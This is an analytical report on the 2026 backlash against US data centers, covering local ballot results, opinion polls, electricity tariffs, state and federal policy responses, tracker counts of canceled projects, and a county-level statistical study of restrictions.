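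Data centers had a more straightforward win in Clarksville, Arkansas, on December 1. Platt (2026) reported in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* that voters approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion project by the company Serverfarm. Most of the bonds are for equipment. Under the plan, the city will lease the project to the developer's companies, which will make negotiated payments instead of paying ordinary property taxes. Serverfarm had already begun construction, and voters were not asked whether the data center should be built.

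Clarksville had two measures, so Ballotpedia's record for the year should now be 46 restrictive results in 49 votes. Two more votes are due in December. On December 8, Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium, and a week later Mandan, North Dakota, votes on banning data centers of 25 megawatts or more.

### What people tell pollsters

Polls cover far more places than the ballots did, but their questions differ. Someone can accept data centers in general but oppose one near their home, or want a national halt without expecting a project nearby.

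Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium* reports the most useful survey for separating the two, because Embold Research asked the same 4,118 registered voters about both, by text message in May 2026. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cite two university polls.

| Poll | Subject | Result |
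|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, fall 2025 | New data centers near the respondent's home | Just over 4 in 10 opposed |
| Heatmap, May 2026 | New data centers near the respondent's home | More than 7 in 10 opposed |
| UMass Amherst, 2026 | An AI data center in the respondent's community | 11% in support |
| Heatmap, May 2026 | A nationwide halt to new construction | Democrats 66% in favor, independents 58%, Republicans 55% |
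| Bowling Green State University, October 2026 | A temporary ban on new construction (Ohioans only) | 71% in favor |

Opposition to nearby data centers rose by almost 30 points in well under a year. In a September 2025 poll that Fortune cited, 44 percent of Americans would have welcomed one nearby, so the country was close to evenly split. Sampling error can't explain a shift this large, since Heatmap's margin of error in May was 1.6 points. That margin doesn't account for possible differences between people who answer a text about data centers and those who ignore it.

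More than half of respondents want to stop data center construction everywhere, so most of the opposition also extends beyond their own neighborhoods. Two results from the Heatmap survey may explain why. Over half of those surveyed put much of the blame for higher power prices on data centers, and almost half expect AI to affect their own lives badly, a worry that developers can't address by installing quieter equipment.

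The 2026 Pew survey results were milder. Fewer than four in ten respondents saw harm to the environment, home energy costs or life nearby, though only 4 to 6 percent saw a benefit. Koyama and colleagues read the research on public opinion as evidence of "conditional acceptance," meaning that people would accept data centers on the right terms. The Pew figures only weakly support this, because people who haven't formed a view of the effects may oppose a data center when someone proposes one, and the later Heatmap result suggests that many now would.

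### From local ballots to national opinion

The ballot results alone can't show what Americans think, because the places that voted were not a random sample. Ballotpedia tracked votes in fewer than 50 of the country's roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in 2026. Many of the measures needed a petition, which takes organized opponents, so towns without them were less likely to vote. Even in Joplin, Missouri, where opponents did organize, they collected only about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, and the city never voted.

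Legal obstacles also keep questions off the ballot. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the city's tax incentives for the Nebius project were not subject to a referendum. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. Officials sometimes give in, as in Mason, Michigan, where the council repealed a disputed data center ordinance instead of sending it to voters.

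Ohio had 21 of the 41 data center measures that Ballotpedia counted for November 3. One reason is that the Conserve Ohio campaign helped many communities draft their ballot language. The state also already had 125 local moratoria (Rogelberg 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). Organizers had hoped for a statewide vote on banning data centers above 25 megawatts, which would have been a much better test of opinion. They needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 1, but the ban was not on the November ballot, and all the data center questions that did appear were local.

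The Bowling Green poll gives a rough idea of how much this selection matters. It found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban. The restrictive side won about 80 percent of the vote in Wilmington and Trenton and 82.4 percent in Granville, where Harris had beaten Trump. The gap is only about ten points, though the poll question differed from the ballot questions and three towns are a small sample. Selection probably made the victories larger than they would have been elsewhere, but the restrictive side would probably have won a majority there too.

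Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Ballot Measures Pass by Wide Margins in Dozens of Communities* describes the places that voted in November as small and rural. In the Heatmap survey, rural voters were almost 10 points more likely than urban and suburban voters to support a moratorium. The results are therefore a better guide to how another small town with a proposed data center would vote than to how Chicago would.

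### State and congressional races in 2026

Even if Republican and Democratic voters both oppose data centers, the issue can change an election result only when the candidates differ on it and voters care enough to switch.

The best-known test was the US Senate race in Ohio. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, made data centers a central part of his campaign, called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers," and won. But he might have won without the issue. He had lost his previous Senate race, in 2024, by less than four points, and Democrats did very well almost everywhere in 2026. They gained a net 262 state legislative seats in the first two days of counting and won majorities in at least 11 more chambers.

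In an NBC exit poll that Whalen cites, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centers were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That figure is not an estimate of how many votes data centers changed. The question combined AI with data centers, so the 56 percent also includes people worried about their jobs or their children's use of chatbots. Voters can also call several issues major in the same poll, and their answers don't show which candidate they chose because of this one.

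The issue can also change policy without costing anyone an election, if politicians who feel threatened change their position in time. In May, when reporters asked about a statewide moratorium, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, described data centers as "a local decision for municipalities." She ordered a statewide pause in July and won re-election in November. Illinois's governor, J.B. Pritzker, announced in June that he would pause tax breaks for data centers.

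*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that some local governments acted within days of the election. On November 9, the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5 to 0 to extend its moratorium until June 30, 2027. That moratorium predated the election, so the results may have made little difference there. The election more likely had a direct effect in Boise, Idaho, where Mayor Lauren McLean proposed a moratorium on "mega data centers" on November 6. The council approved it four days later, although the city had no applications to build such a data center.

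## How have companies, states and the federal government responded?

Most responses to the opposition raise the cost of a data center or attach conditions to it, and few stop a project. Companies have promised to pay for the power equipment they need and have sought support from towns and politicians. Officials who want the projects have looked for ways around local zoning, but by July 2026 only West Virginia had overridden it. Other officials have paused tax breaks and, in Texas, new grid connections. The richest companies can afford to pay more, so the measures that delay them probably matter most.

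### How a large-load tariff works

A large-load tariff makes a data center pay much of the cost if it never opens or uses less power than it asked for. AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus and other parts of the state, had already stopped connecting new data centers when it proposed one in May 2024. The state's utility commission approved a version in July 2025 and ordered the company to lift its pause (PUCO, 2025).

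The tariff covers new data centers larger than 25 megawatts. The law firm Vorys and the trade publication Utility Dive describe its main terms:

- Minimum bill: the customer pays for up to 85 percent of the capacity in its contract even if it uses much less. The earlier minimum was 65 percent.
- Contract length: the data center has up to four years to reach its full load and must then stay for at least eight more. Payments in the first four years are based on 50, 65, 80 and 90 percent of the contracted load, according to Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent*.
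- Exit fee: a customer that leaves after year eight but before the contract ends can pay three years of minimum charges.
- Collateral: a company without a strong credit rating and plenty of cash has to put up more security.

Suppose a data center contracts for 300 megawatts but uses only 150, at a hypothetical price of $10 a month per kilowatt. The utility would bill it for 255 megawatts, or $2.55 million a month, instead of $1.5 million for the 150 it uses. The exit fee would be about $92 million, or about 2.5 percent of the cost of Applied Digital's $3.6 billion campus in Boyce, Louisiana. A fee that size probably wouldn't deter a company that has a tenant and intends to build, but it could easily deter a developer with no tenant and only an option on farmland.

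Data center developers asked AEP Ohio for about 30,000 megawatts of power. Developers behind only about 13,000 megawatts of those requests were willing to pay for an engineering study, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). By February 2026, they had signed contracts for 5,642 megawatts, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

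AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects, as intended. Critics say the utility had overstated demand, and the dispute has gone to the state's supreme court, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*. The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) that the tariff could drive data centers to other states. The figures are compatible with all three views, because they don't show how many of the missing 24,000 megawatts were real projects that went elsewhere.

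The tariff didn't end data center growth in the region. AEP Ohio has nearly 18,000 megawatts of data centers under contract, including those signed on earlier terms, while its Ohio customers' combined peak demand in recent years was at most 10,500 megawatts.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement behind Ohio's tariff. Their alternative would have shifted more costs onto households, according to *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), a fact sheet from the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for residential customers. In March 2026 all four companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, along with OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

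In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies promised to "build, bring, or buy" the new power generation they need and to pay for all the new delivery equipment that serves their data centers. They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity. Ohio's minimum bill is based on the same idea. The companies also promised to invest in local communities and coordinate with grid operators.

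The pledge is much weaker than a tariff. The proclamation contains no penalty, deadline or reporting requirement, and under its terms the companies will negotiate their rates "voluntarily." The law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* (2026) describes it as the industry's own commitment in place of new statutory mandates. Developers such as Vantage and Applied Digital did not sign. A signatory's demand can still push up PJM's capacity price if the forecast includes its data centers before its new power plants are ready. The pledge may be most useful to state regulators, who can cite it when a signatory argues against a tariff.

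Some companies had already made commitments of their own. Earlier in 2026, Microsoft pledged to pay more for its data centers' electricity, Heatmap reported. Google had made a more specific commitment before that, agreeing to spend $28.5 million on water works in The Dalles, Oregon.

### Making data centers pay by law

On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which could turn part of the pledge into a legal duty. The Senate had passed it 62 to 33 and the House 249 to 176 (MPR News, *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews*, 2026). Most of the act aims to speed up permits for energy and other infrastructure. But it also directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). Utilities will have to report their electricity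 sales to data centers separately.

*Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the consultancy Grid Strategies, estimates that data centers could pay $55 billion in transmission costs under the act, $35 billion more than under the old policy. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the act's sponsors, says the estimate covers ten years. The extra $35 billion would then average $3.5 billion a year, about half a percent of the $725 billion that the largest US technology companies budgeted for capital spending in 2026.

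The permitting act that President Trump signed requires regulators to write a rule protecting other customers from the costs of serving large electricity users (Lala, 2026, *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right*), but they have not yet done so. Energy Secretary Chris Wright overstated how much has changed so far when he told reporters that a developer must now supply its own power and bring capital upfront (ABC News, 2026, *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*). Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, expects new lobbying over what data centers will pay.

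Federal officials were already working on the problem in PJM. In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered PJM to justify or change its rules for large customers. Consumer advocates from five states objected that the order didn't address who pays for upgrades to the wider network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). In October, the Energy Department asked for a way to track whether each project opens, shrinks or is canceled, so that the customers responsible for new power plants can be charged for them (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). That could shift some of what PJM's customers now pay for unbuilt data centers.

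A House bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would require state commissions to consider, but not necessarily adopt, rules that cover power plants and local lines as well as transmission, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge*. A committee approved the bill in July 2026, but it has not become law.

According to Debtwire's *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs* (2026), 16 states enacted 30 data center laws from January to mid-June 2026 without waiting for Congress. Ten of the laws were mainly meant to protect households from higher electricity costs. Virginia's law applies to customers of 25 megawatts or more, Oklahoma's to data centers of 75 megawatts or more, and Alabama's to data centers of 150 megawatts or more. Idaho requires a state-approved contract that passes a "no harm test" for existing customers.

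### Persuading towns and politicians

Companies also try to make their projects more welcome by paying for local services, disclosing plans earlier or using less water. Caleb Max, who heads a trade group for AI companies, told Heatmap that the industry should admit that living next to a data center "is not an ideal situation." He thinks the people nearby need to feel the benefits more tangibly.

Companies' offers to communities usually cost little compared with the project, but whether they win approval is much less clear. Saline Township, Michigan, accepted about $14 million from the developer of a multibillion-dollar campus, but only to settle a lawsuit. In San Marcos, Texas, a data center proposal was defeated a second time despite promises to use less water. Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved financing for a project that will make negotiated payments to the city, but construction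 had already begun.

Those cases may make benefit packages look less effective than they are, because a council that accepts an offer without a fight gets little press. Still, a package can only win over people who object to the terms of a project. Jon Green, a county supervisor in Johnson County, Iowa, told Heatmap he wasn't sure that any responsible data center would be economically feasible. His county adopted a one-year moratorium in 2025, although developers had shown almost no interest in the county.

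Earlier disclosure by a developer removes the complaint about secrecy but gives opponents more time to organize. Saving water can mean using more electricity, but some developers in Idaho may have no choice, because a law enacted in April aims to stop certain data centers from consuming water for cooling.

The industry's political spending is much larger than most local offers. The main example is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a type of group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts independently of candidates' campaigns. It started with $140 million to support pro-AI candidates, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly gave $50 million each. Employees of AI companies have set up a rival group, the Guardrails Alliance, which relies on small donations.

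Leading the Future's $140 million is for AI policy in general, not only data centers. A national fund is also better suited to influencing Congress or a state legislature than a county zoning vote. All seven local measures advising officials to support data centers, the industry's most direct appeals to voters, failed in November 2026.

### Going around local governments

The most direct way for a state to overcome local opposition is preemption, which takes the decision away from the town or county so that a local refusal no longer stops the project. By July 2026, only West Virginia had done this for data centers, according to the American Planning Association's *State Limits on Local Zoning* (2026). The West Virginia law overrides local zoning for facilities of 90 megawatts or more.

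By the same count, 21 states already override local zoning for energy facilities above a certain size, including large wind and solar farms. Legislators have less reason to do this for data centers, which most voters now oppose. Some states have taken smaller steps, such as requiring fewer permits, setting deadlines for local decisions or limiting the grounds for refusal, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. These steps mainly save developers time, though narrower grounds for refusal can also change whether a project is approved.

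| Measure | Status | Effect on local power |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia's zoning law | Law | Overrides local zoning at 90 MW and above |
| New Hampshire's SB 439 | Proposal in July 2026 | Would limit local zoning |
| Pennsylvania's SB 939 | Proposal | None on data center zoning, because lawmakers removed those limits |
| Florida's SB 484 | Law | Protects local power to set stricter rules or refuse |
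| South Dakota's SB 135 | Law | Stops the state from limiting local power to regulate or ban |
| Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act | Proposal in Congress | Would stop federal agencies from overriding state or local zoning outside federal land |

In 2025, the House passed a moratorium on state and local AI rules that would also have covered rules limiting data centers, according to the Center for American Progress Action, an advocacy group that opposed it. The moratorium did not become law. The Trump administration has issued executive orders to speed up federal permits, but the orders don't override state authority over land use or utilities, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

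The December 2026 permitting act limits both lawsuits over permits and the length and scope of reviews under two major environmental laws. It also gives the federal government more power to approve certain large transmission lines. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, called it a major boost to the AI boom, while the Sierra Club said it "strips away power from communities and Tribes." Both descriptions are partly right, because power for data centers may arrive sooner, and people who object to a pipeline or power line will have less ability to challenge it in court. But developers who need a rezoning still have to get it from the local government.

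Building on federal land is another way to avoid county restrictions, because local zoning generally can't block federal projects there. In July 2025, the Energy Department selected four of its sites for AI data centers. Oregon's senators tried to amend the permitting act to ban data centers on public land, according to MPR News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). Even on federal land, a data center may need new power lines that cross other people's property.

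Developers can bypass the utility, though not the county, by generating their own power on site. A developer with its own gas turbines doesn't have to wait for new lines, and one that never connects to the grid also avoids much of the grid's cost. The DATA Act, a proposal in Congress, would make it easier for large users to run on self-contained power systems, according to Must Read Alaska's *Begich Introduces Companion Bill to Meet Data Center Energy Demands*. But a private power plant can make the zoning fight harder, as Balico's gas plant did in Pittsylvania County, Virginia.

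### Withdrawing tax breaks and slowing approvals

Most state restrictions regulate data centers without banning them. In 2025 legislators introduced more than 200 data center bills across all 50 states, and more than 40 became law, according to McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation* (2026). Debtwire counted about 200 bills in 46 states by mid-June 2026. Thirty of those passed, including the ten ratepayer laws, ten laws on the grid and energy planning, five on water and the environment, and five on tax breaks.

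McGuireWoods counts at least 12 states that have frozen tax incentives, many by pausing or limiting new deals. An Arizona law stops new tax credits for three years, and Illinois's governor announced a two-year pause. Ohio's governor had the state stop considering new exemption requests while legislators study the issue. Washington removed some exemptions, and Indiana now requires data centers to reach an agreement with local officials before claiming state incentives.

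Losing a sales-tax exemption can cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than the exit fee in the Ohio example. New reporting rules cost much less. Utah requires large data centers to report their water use to the state, and Virginia requires monthly figures on the water supplied to many of them. These rules make promises about water easier to check, but they don't prevent a project.

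Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, issued an executive order on August 18, 2026, that sets standards for projects above 25 megawatts. The standards include paying all the capital costs of the power equipment a project needs, negotiating community benefits and using a rising share of clean energy. McGuireWoods calls the standards binding, but the order also has a permitting track for projects that don't meet them. Those projects lose the state's tax exemption, and the state won't start its environmental review until they have every local approval. Projects that meet the standards get state and local reviews at the same time.

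The state issues no permits on either track until the local approvals are complete. McGuireWoods, which advises developers, says this effectively gives communities a veto and could amount to a moratorium in many places. Local governments could already refuse a rezoning, so the order probably adds less to their power than the firm suggests. Its effect on timing is clearer. If the local and state reviews each take a year, a project on the slower track would need two years, while a compliant project might need one.

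Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, went further on August 3, pausing new data center connections to the grid until the state's grid operator and utility commission complete an audit. The order followed a 2025 law that gave the state more oversight of very large customers. An audit can separate serious requests from speculative ones, as Ohio's tariff does by asking for money, but the pause also delays the serious ones. Texas has been a leading destination for the largest AI sites, unlike New York, which paused some environmental permits. A long pause in Texas could therefore delay far more computing power than New York's, except at sites that generate their own electricity.

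### A price, a condition or a stop

Outside the pauses in Texas and New York, the state and federal measures mostly let a developer build if it pays more or meets certain standards. Microsoft or Google can pay a minimum bill for 12 years and can probably absorb the loss of a tax exemption. But a small developer may be unable to post the collateral that a tariff requires, in which case the tariff stops its project.

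Many of the politicians behind these measures prefer conditions to moratoriums. Heinrich opposes a moratorium because he expects data centers to move to communities with "the least ability to push back," according to E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*. But meeting conditions can make a project easier to approve, which is a drawback for opponents. AEP Ohio, for example, refused to connect any new data centers until it had a tariff, and had to start connecting them again once the state approved one.

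## How many projects has opposition stopped?

Opponents had probably helped stop more than 70 data center projects in the United States by the end of September 2026, most of them since the middle of 2025. This count is much more useful than the dollar totals in headlines, which measure what developers announced rather than what they would have built. The main statistical comparison suggests that local restrictions may have reduced construction a little, but its results are also compatible with no effect.

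### Three counts

Three organizations publish the most widely quoted figures. Data Center Watch calls a project blocked when officials refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition. It calls a project delayed when reviews, lawsuits or opposition have disrupted the schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. Heatmap's data service, Heatmap Pro, counts only cancellations that followed local opposition.

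Gutierrez compiled the third count for Carbon Direct, now called Relae. The count covers projects of at least 100 megawatts and smaller ones that their developers described as serving AI, and it includes stalled proposals. He left out projects that failed for reasons other than opposition, such as trouble getting a grid connection.

Some of the figures in the table come from news reports. Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter of 2025 are from Crosley's *The $64 Billion Backlash* (2026), those for all of 2025 are from Fortune (2026), and those for the second quarter of 2026 are from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The total for the first quarter of 2026 is from Data Center Watch's own *Q1 2026*. The latest figures for the other two trackers are from Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) and McLaren's *Data center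 cancellations double* (2026).

| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | May 2024 to March 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 16 | $64 billion | no total |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 20 | $98 billion | no total |
| Data Center Watch | All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | at least 48 | $156 billion | no total |
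| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 | about $130 billion | no total |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | no total |
| Heatmap Pro | 2023 | Canceled | 2 | no total | no total |
| Heatmap Pro | 2024 | Canceled | 6 | no total | no total |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Canceled | at least 25 | no total | at least 4.7 GW |
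| Heatmap Pro | January to March 2026 | Canceled | more than 20 | no total | 3.5 GW |
| Heatmap Pro | January to September 2026 | Canceled | no total | at least $260 billion | no total |
| Carbon Direct | January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | Refused, withdrawn or stalled | 46 | $137–172 billion | 8.2 GW, from 15 projects |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | Refused or withdrawn | 16 | $64 billion | no total |

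The estimate of more than 70 canceled projects combines two sources. Heatmap Pro's counts total more than 53 cancellations from 2023 through March 2026, and Relae found another 16 from July to September. The sum is rough because the two sources use different rules, but their periods don't overlap, and it leaves out April to June 2026.

*Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's running total since 2024 as $271 million. This must be a mistake for $271 billion, because the third quarter alone came to $64 billion.

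Cancellations have increased, according to the trackers. Relae counted 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Heatmap Pro estimates that developers lost projects worth about $130 billion in that quarter, as much as in the first half of the year and more than in all of 2025. Data Center Watch's total fell between the first and second quarters of 2026, but this doesn't contradict the other counts, because its total includes delays and a project counted as delayed in March may not be canceled until August.

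Local governments also seem to be refusing more projects outright. In Gutierrez's data, developers withdrew 20 projects before a formal vote, while officials denied seven and banned three through zoning. In Relae's third-quarter data, officials denied seven and banned four, and developers withdrew five.

### What goes into a dollar total

Data Center Watch's first report lists every project in its $64 billion total. Blocked projects account for $18 billion and delayed projects for $46 billion. Officials had approved four of the delayed projects by the time the report came out, although some of these needed further permits. The total combines projects that will never open with delayed ones such as a data center in Santa Clara, California, which the planning commission refused in March 2024 and the city council approved five months later.

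Two projects make up 60 percent of the $64 billion: the Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia, at $24.7 billion, and a campus that the developer Tract planned in Arizona, at $14 billion. One or two proposals of this size can make a quarter's total look like a surge in opposition. In the second quarter of 2025, the average project in Data Center Watch's count was worth $4.9 billion. A year later the average was $1.5 billion, so the total value was lower even though opposition had blocked or delayed more than twice as many projects.

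Adding the totals for each period would count some projects more than once, because the 2025 total includes the second quarter and overlaps with the first report. Projects can also change category. The Digital Gateway counted as delayed in March 2025, before it lost in court, so its $24.7 billion could correctly appear in several totals.

Adding the trackers' totals together would count some projects more than once, because the trackers overlap. Gutierrez used Data Center Watch as a source. His totals of six cancellations in 2024 and 25 in 2025 are identical to Heatmap Pro's, and he cites Heatmap's article on them. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) repeats these numbers. The matching counts may therefore all come from one piece of research.

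The value of a project is often a guess. Santa Clara's entry is $79 million, which is what the owner paid for the property. Gutierrez lists Amazon's Warrenton project at $39 million, the cost of its land, while Data Center Watch gives it no value. He estimated some other values from the limited information available, and 11 projects had no usable figure at all. That is one reason his total is a range. His summary then says that opposition led to the cancellation of more than $170 billion, which uses the top of the range and treats 14 stalled projects as canceled. (His outcome categories also add up to 47 projects instead of 46.)

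When a $10 billion project is canceled early, the developer loses its fees, its option payments and some time, but can spend the construction money elsewhere. The Uptime Institute found that cancellations typically come very early, while the developer is acquiring land or seeking zoning approval. In the cases it described from early 2026, nobody had invested in physical infrastructure.

Comparing canceled projects with annual spending is also misleading, because developers would have spent the money over the whole life of their construction plans. Heatmap News compares its $260 billion in canceled projects with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies were expected to invest in data centers and AI in 2026, and concludes that the backlash may be taking "a meaningful bite" out of the boom. If developers had spread the $260 billion over five years, they would have spent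 $52 billion a year.

The dollar totals are also incomplete. According to Heatmap News, only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment, and its figures leave out some projects that state moratoriums have stalled. No tracker can count projects that developers dropped before announcing them, or never proposed because they expected local opposition in a county. The totals could therefore understate the investment that opponents have turned away while still far overstating how much more the country would have built without opposition.

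Data Center Watch sells its detailed reports, Heatmap Pro sells market intelligence, and Carbon Direct advises companies on such risks. All three therefore gain if developers believe that local opposition is a large and growing danger, though that doesn't make their counts wrong.

### Did opposition cause the cancellations?

Data Center Watch itself warned that attributing delays only to opposition "oversimplifies a complex landscape," since projects also depend on power, regulation, incentives and the market. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy that works for data center developers, made two similar criticisms of the $64 billion figure.

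The first objection was that permitting processes or changes in regulation had caused many of the delays. This is true, but the objection is weaker than it seems, because opponents apply their pressure through permitting. If a planning commission defers a project after 200 residents complain about noise, both the permitting process and the opposition caused the delay.

Exponent's second criticism was that several large projects on the blocked list had faced no opposition from local groups, and that their developers had proposed something similar nearby. The report doesn't support this as stated, since it describes residents' objections to all six blocked projects. But the largest, Tract's, partly fits the criticism. Gutierrez found that the proposal never reached a public hearing and drew almost no public testimony. Professional planners in two neighboring cities wrote formal letters against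 it, citing building heights and conflicts with local plans, while a citizens' campaign was still growing. Tract withdrew, and a few months later announced a similar project in the same area with the mayor's support.

Tract's campus accounts for $14 billion of the $18 billion in projects that Data Center Watch counted as blocked in its first report.

The developer DC Blox withdrew a $500 million proposal near Richmond, Virginia, in November 2024 and returned in February with a smaller building on part of the same site that needs no rezoning. Data Center Watch still lists the original proposal as blocked, although its own rule is to reclassify revived projects as delayed. It treats a move to a nearby site as a separate project, so the original stays in its total of blocked projects even if the replacement opens.

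### Out of how many?

Cancellations are best judged as a share of proposed projects. In January 2026, Heatmap Pro counted 770 planned data centers in the country, and at least 99 of them, or 13 percent, faced opposition. It also found that about 40 percent of projects with sustained opposition are eventually canceled. If that rate held for all 99, opponents would stop about 40 of the 770 projects, or 5 percent.

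Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* (2026) points out that cancellations rose partly because developers proposed more projects. That can't explain the whole increase unless proposals, like cancellations, quadrupled between 2024 and 2025.

The 5 percent figure is probably out of date. Heatmap News reported that by October 2026, about $1 trillion of planned investment faced sustained or meaningful opposition, and developers had canceled about half of the projects that met a backlash that year. Bisnow cites an estimate that the whole US construction pipeline was worth $1.7 trillion in February. The two dollar figures come from different sources and months, so their ratio is not a reliable share, but they suggest that far more than 13 percent of planned investment is now contested.

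Data Center Watch gives a higher figure. It counted 45 projects as blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026, which amounted to more than half of the large projects it began tracking in that period, TechSpot reported. But a group that looks for opposition is more likely to notice a disputed project than an uncontroversial one, so this share is probably too high for projects in general. Some commentators have said that half of all US data centers due in 2026 were delayed or canceled, for any reason. SemiAnalysis, which tracks construction at individual sites, rejects that claim, though it confirms some delays and cancellations.

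Many of the canceled projects might never have opened anyway. Gizmodo reported that Peter Freed, formerly Meta's director of energy strategy, expects only about 10 percent of current projects to be completed. If he is right, and if the 25 projects canceled in 2025, totaling 4.7 gigawatts, were typical, opposition that year prevented two or three data centers with about 0.5 gigawatts of capacity. His figure is one person's estimate, and a project that has reached a zoning fight may be more likely than most to be built. Any estimate of what opposition has stopped depends heavily on the share of projects that would otherwise have been completed, which nobody knows well.

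### When local governments act

Miklian started with 2,191 projects, whatever their outcome, and matched them with local restrictions, because a tracker of failed projects can't show what would have happened without opposition. He drew the projects from two public databases, federal environmental records and Epoch AI, and combined entries that belonged to the same campus.

His clearest result is that counties were more likely to adopt a first restriction soon after a project was announced. He followed 274 counties with a dated first announcement and 2,507 counties with no recorded project, month by month, until each adopted its first restriction or the data ended in October 2026. In a typical month, about one county in 1,000 adopted one. In the month of an announcement and the five months after it, the monthly rate was 1.76 percentage points higher than in the comparison counties at the same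 time. Over those six months, this adds up to roughly a 10 percent chance of a restriction that would not otherwise have come then.

The increase fell to 0.38 points in the next six months, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and was 0.49 points after that. The overall increase after an announcement was similar when Miklian compared counties only with others in the same state. This is good evidence that announcements prompt restrictions, usually quickly, but it doesn't show that quick restrictions work better than slow ones.

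### Whether restrictions spread

Miklian tested whether restrictions spread between neighboring counties that share an opposition group, and through two looser connections. The table covers the three months after a connected county adopted its first restriction. The last column adjusts for the state, the month and whether the county had its own project, among other things.

| Connection to the earlier county | County-months ending in a first restriction | Estimated increase in the monthly rate (95% interval) |
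|---|---|---|
| Neighbor with a shared opposition group | 5 of 54 | 5.76 points (−1.22 to 12.73) |
| Shared opposition group, no common border | 14 of 202 | 1.41 points (−0.15 to 2.97) |
| Shared news website, no common border | 9 of 280 | 0.88 points (−0.90 to 2.67) |

All three estimates are positive, but their intervals all include zero. The data on opposition groups are also poor. When language models checked 100 of the tracker's records against excerpts from their sources, they found full support for the named group in seven and partial support in ten. A "shared group" may therefore often be an error in the records.

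Even a clear pattern would not prove that councils copy one another, because nearby places may be reacting to the same developer. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June 2026 after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026*. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached nearby communities.

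### Whether early restrictions reduce construction

Miklian knew the county and the month of the announcement for 898 projects. For 110 of them, a government in the same county adopted a restriction in the month of the announcement or the next five months. By October 2026, developers had started building 18 of those 110 projects, or 16 percent, and 370 of the other 788, or 47 percent.

Most of this gap comes from the age of the projects. Developers announced 86 of the 110 in 2026, so they had at most ten months to break ground on those. Suppose restrictions had no effect, and developers had started 60 percent of the projects they announced before 2026 and 10 percent of those they announced in 2026. About 21 percent of the 110 would then have started. If three-quarters of the other 788 were older projects, almost 48 percent of that group would have started, a gap of 27 points.

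To deal with this problem, Miklian compared projects from the same month and adjusted for their size. The gap then shrank from 31 percentage points to 7.9, with a 95 percent interval from 16.75 points fewer starts to 1.99 points more. For 110 projects, that means about nine fewer starts, with an interval from 18 fewer to two more. He also tried longer and shorter periods after the announcement and gave every project the same amount of time to start. The estimate was negative each time, but the interval always included zero.

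Some features of the data probably make any real effect look smaller. Miklian matched projects and restrictions by county, so some of the 110 projects may have been outside the city or township that imposed the restriction. The 110 also include the Nebius project that Independence, Missouri, exempted. Without it, the estimate grows slightly, to 8.8 points, and the interval still includes zero. A restriction can't prevent construction that has already begun. Of the 18 projects that started construction, two did so before the restriction and one after it. The month is unknown for the other 15.

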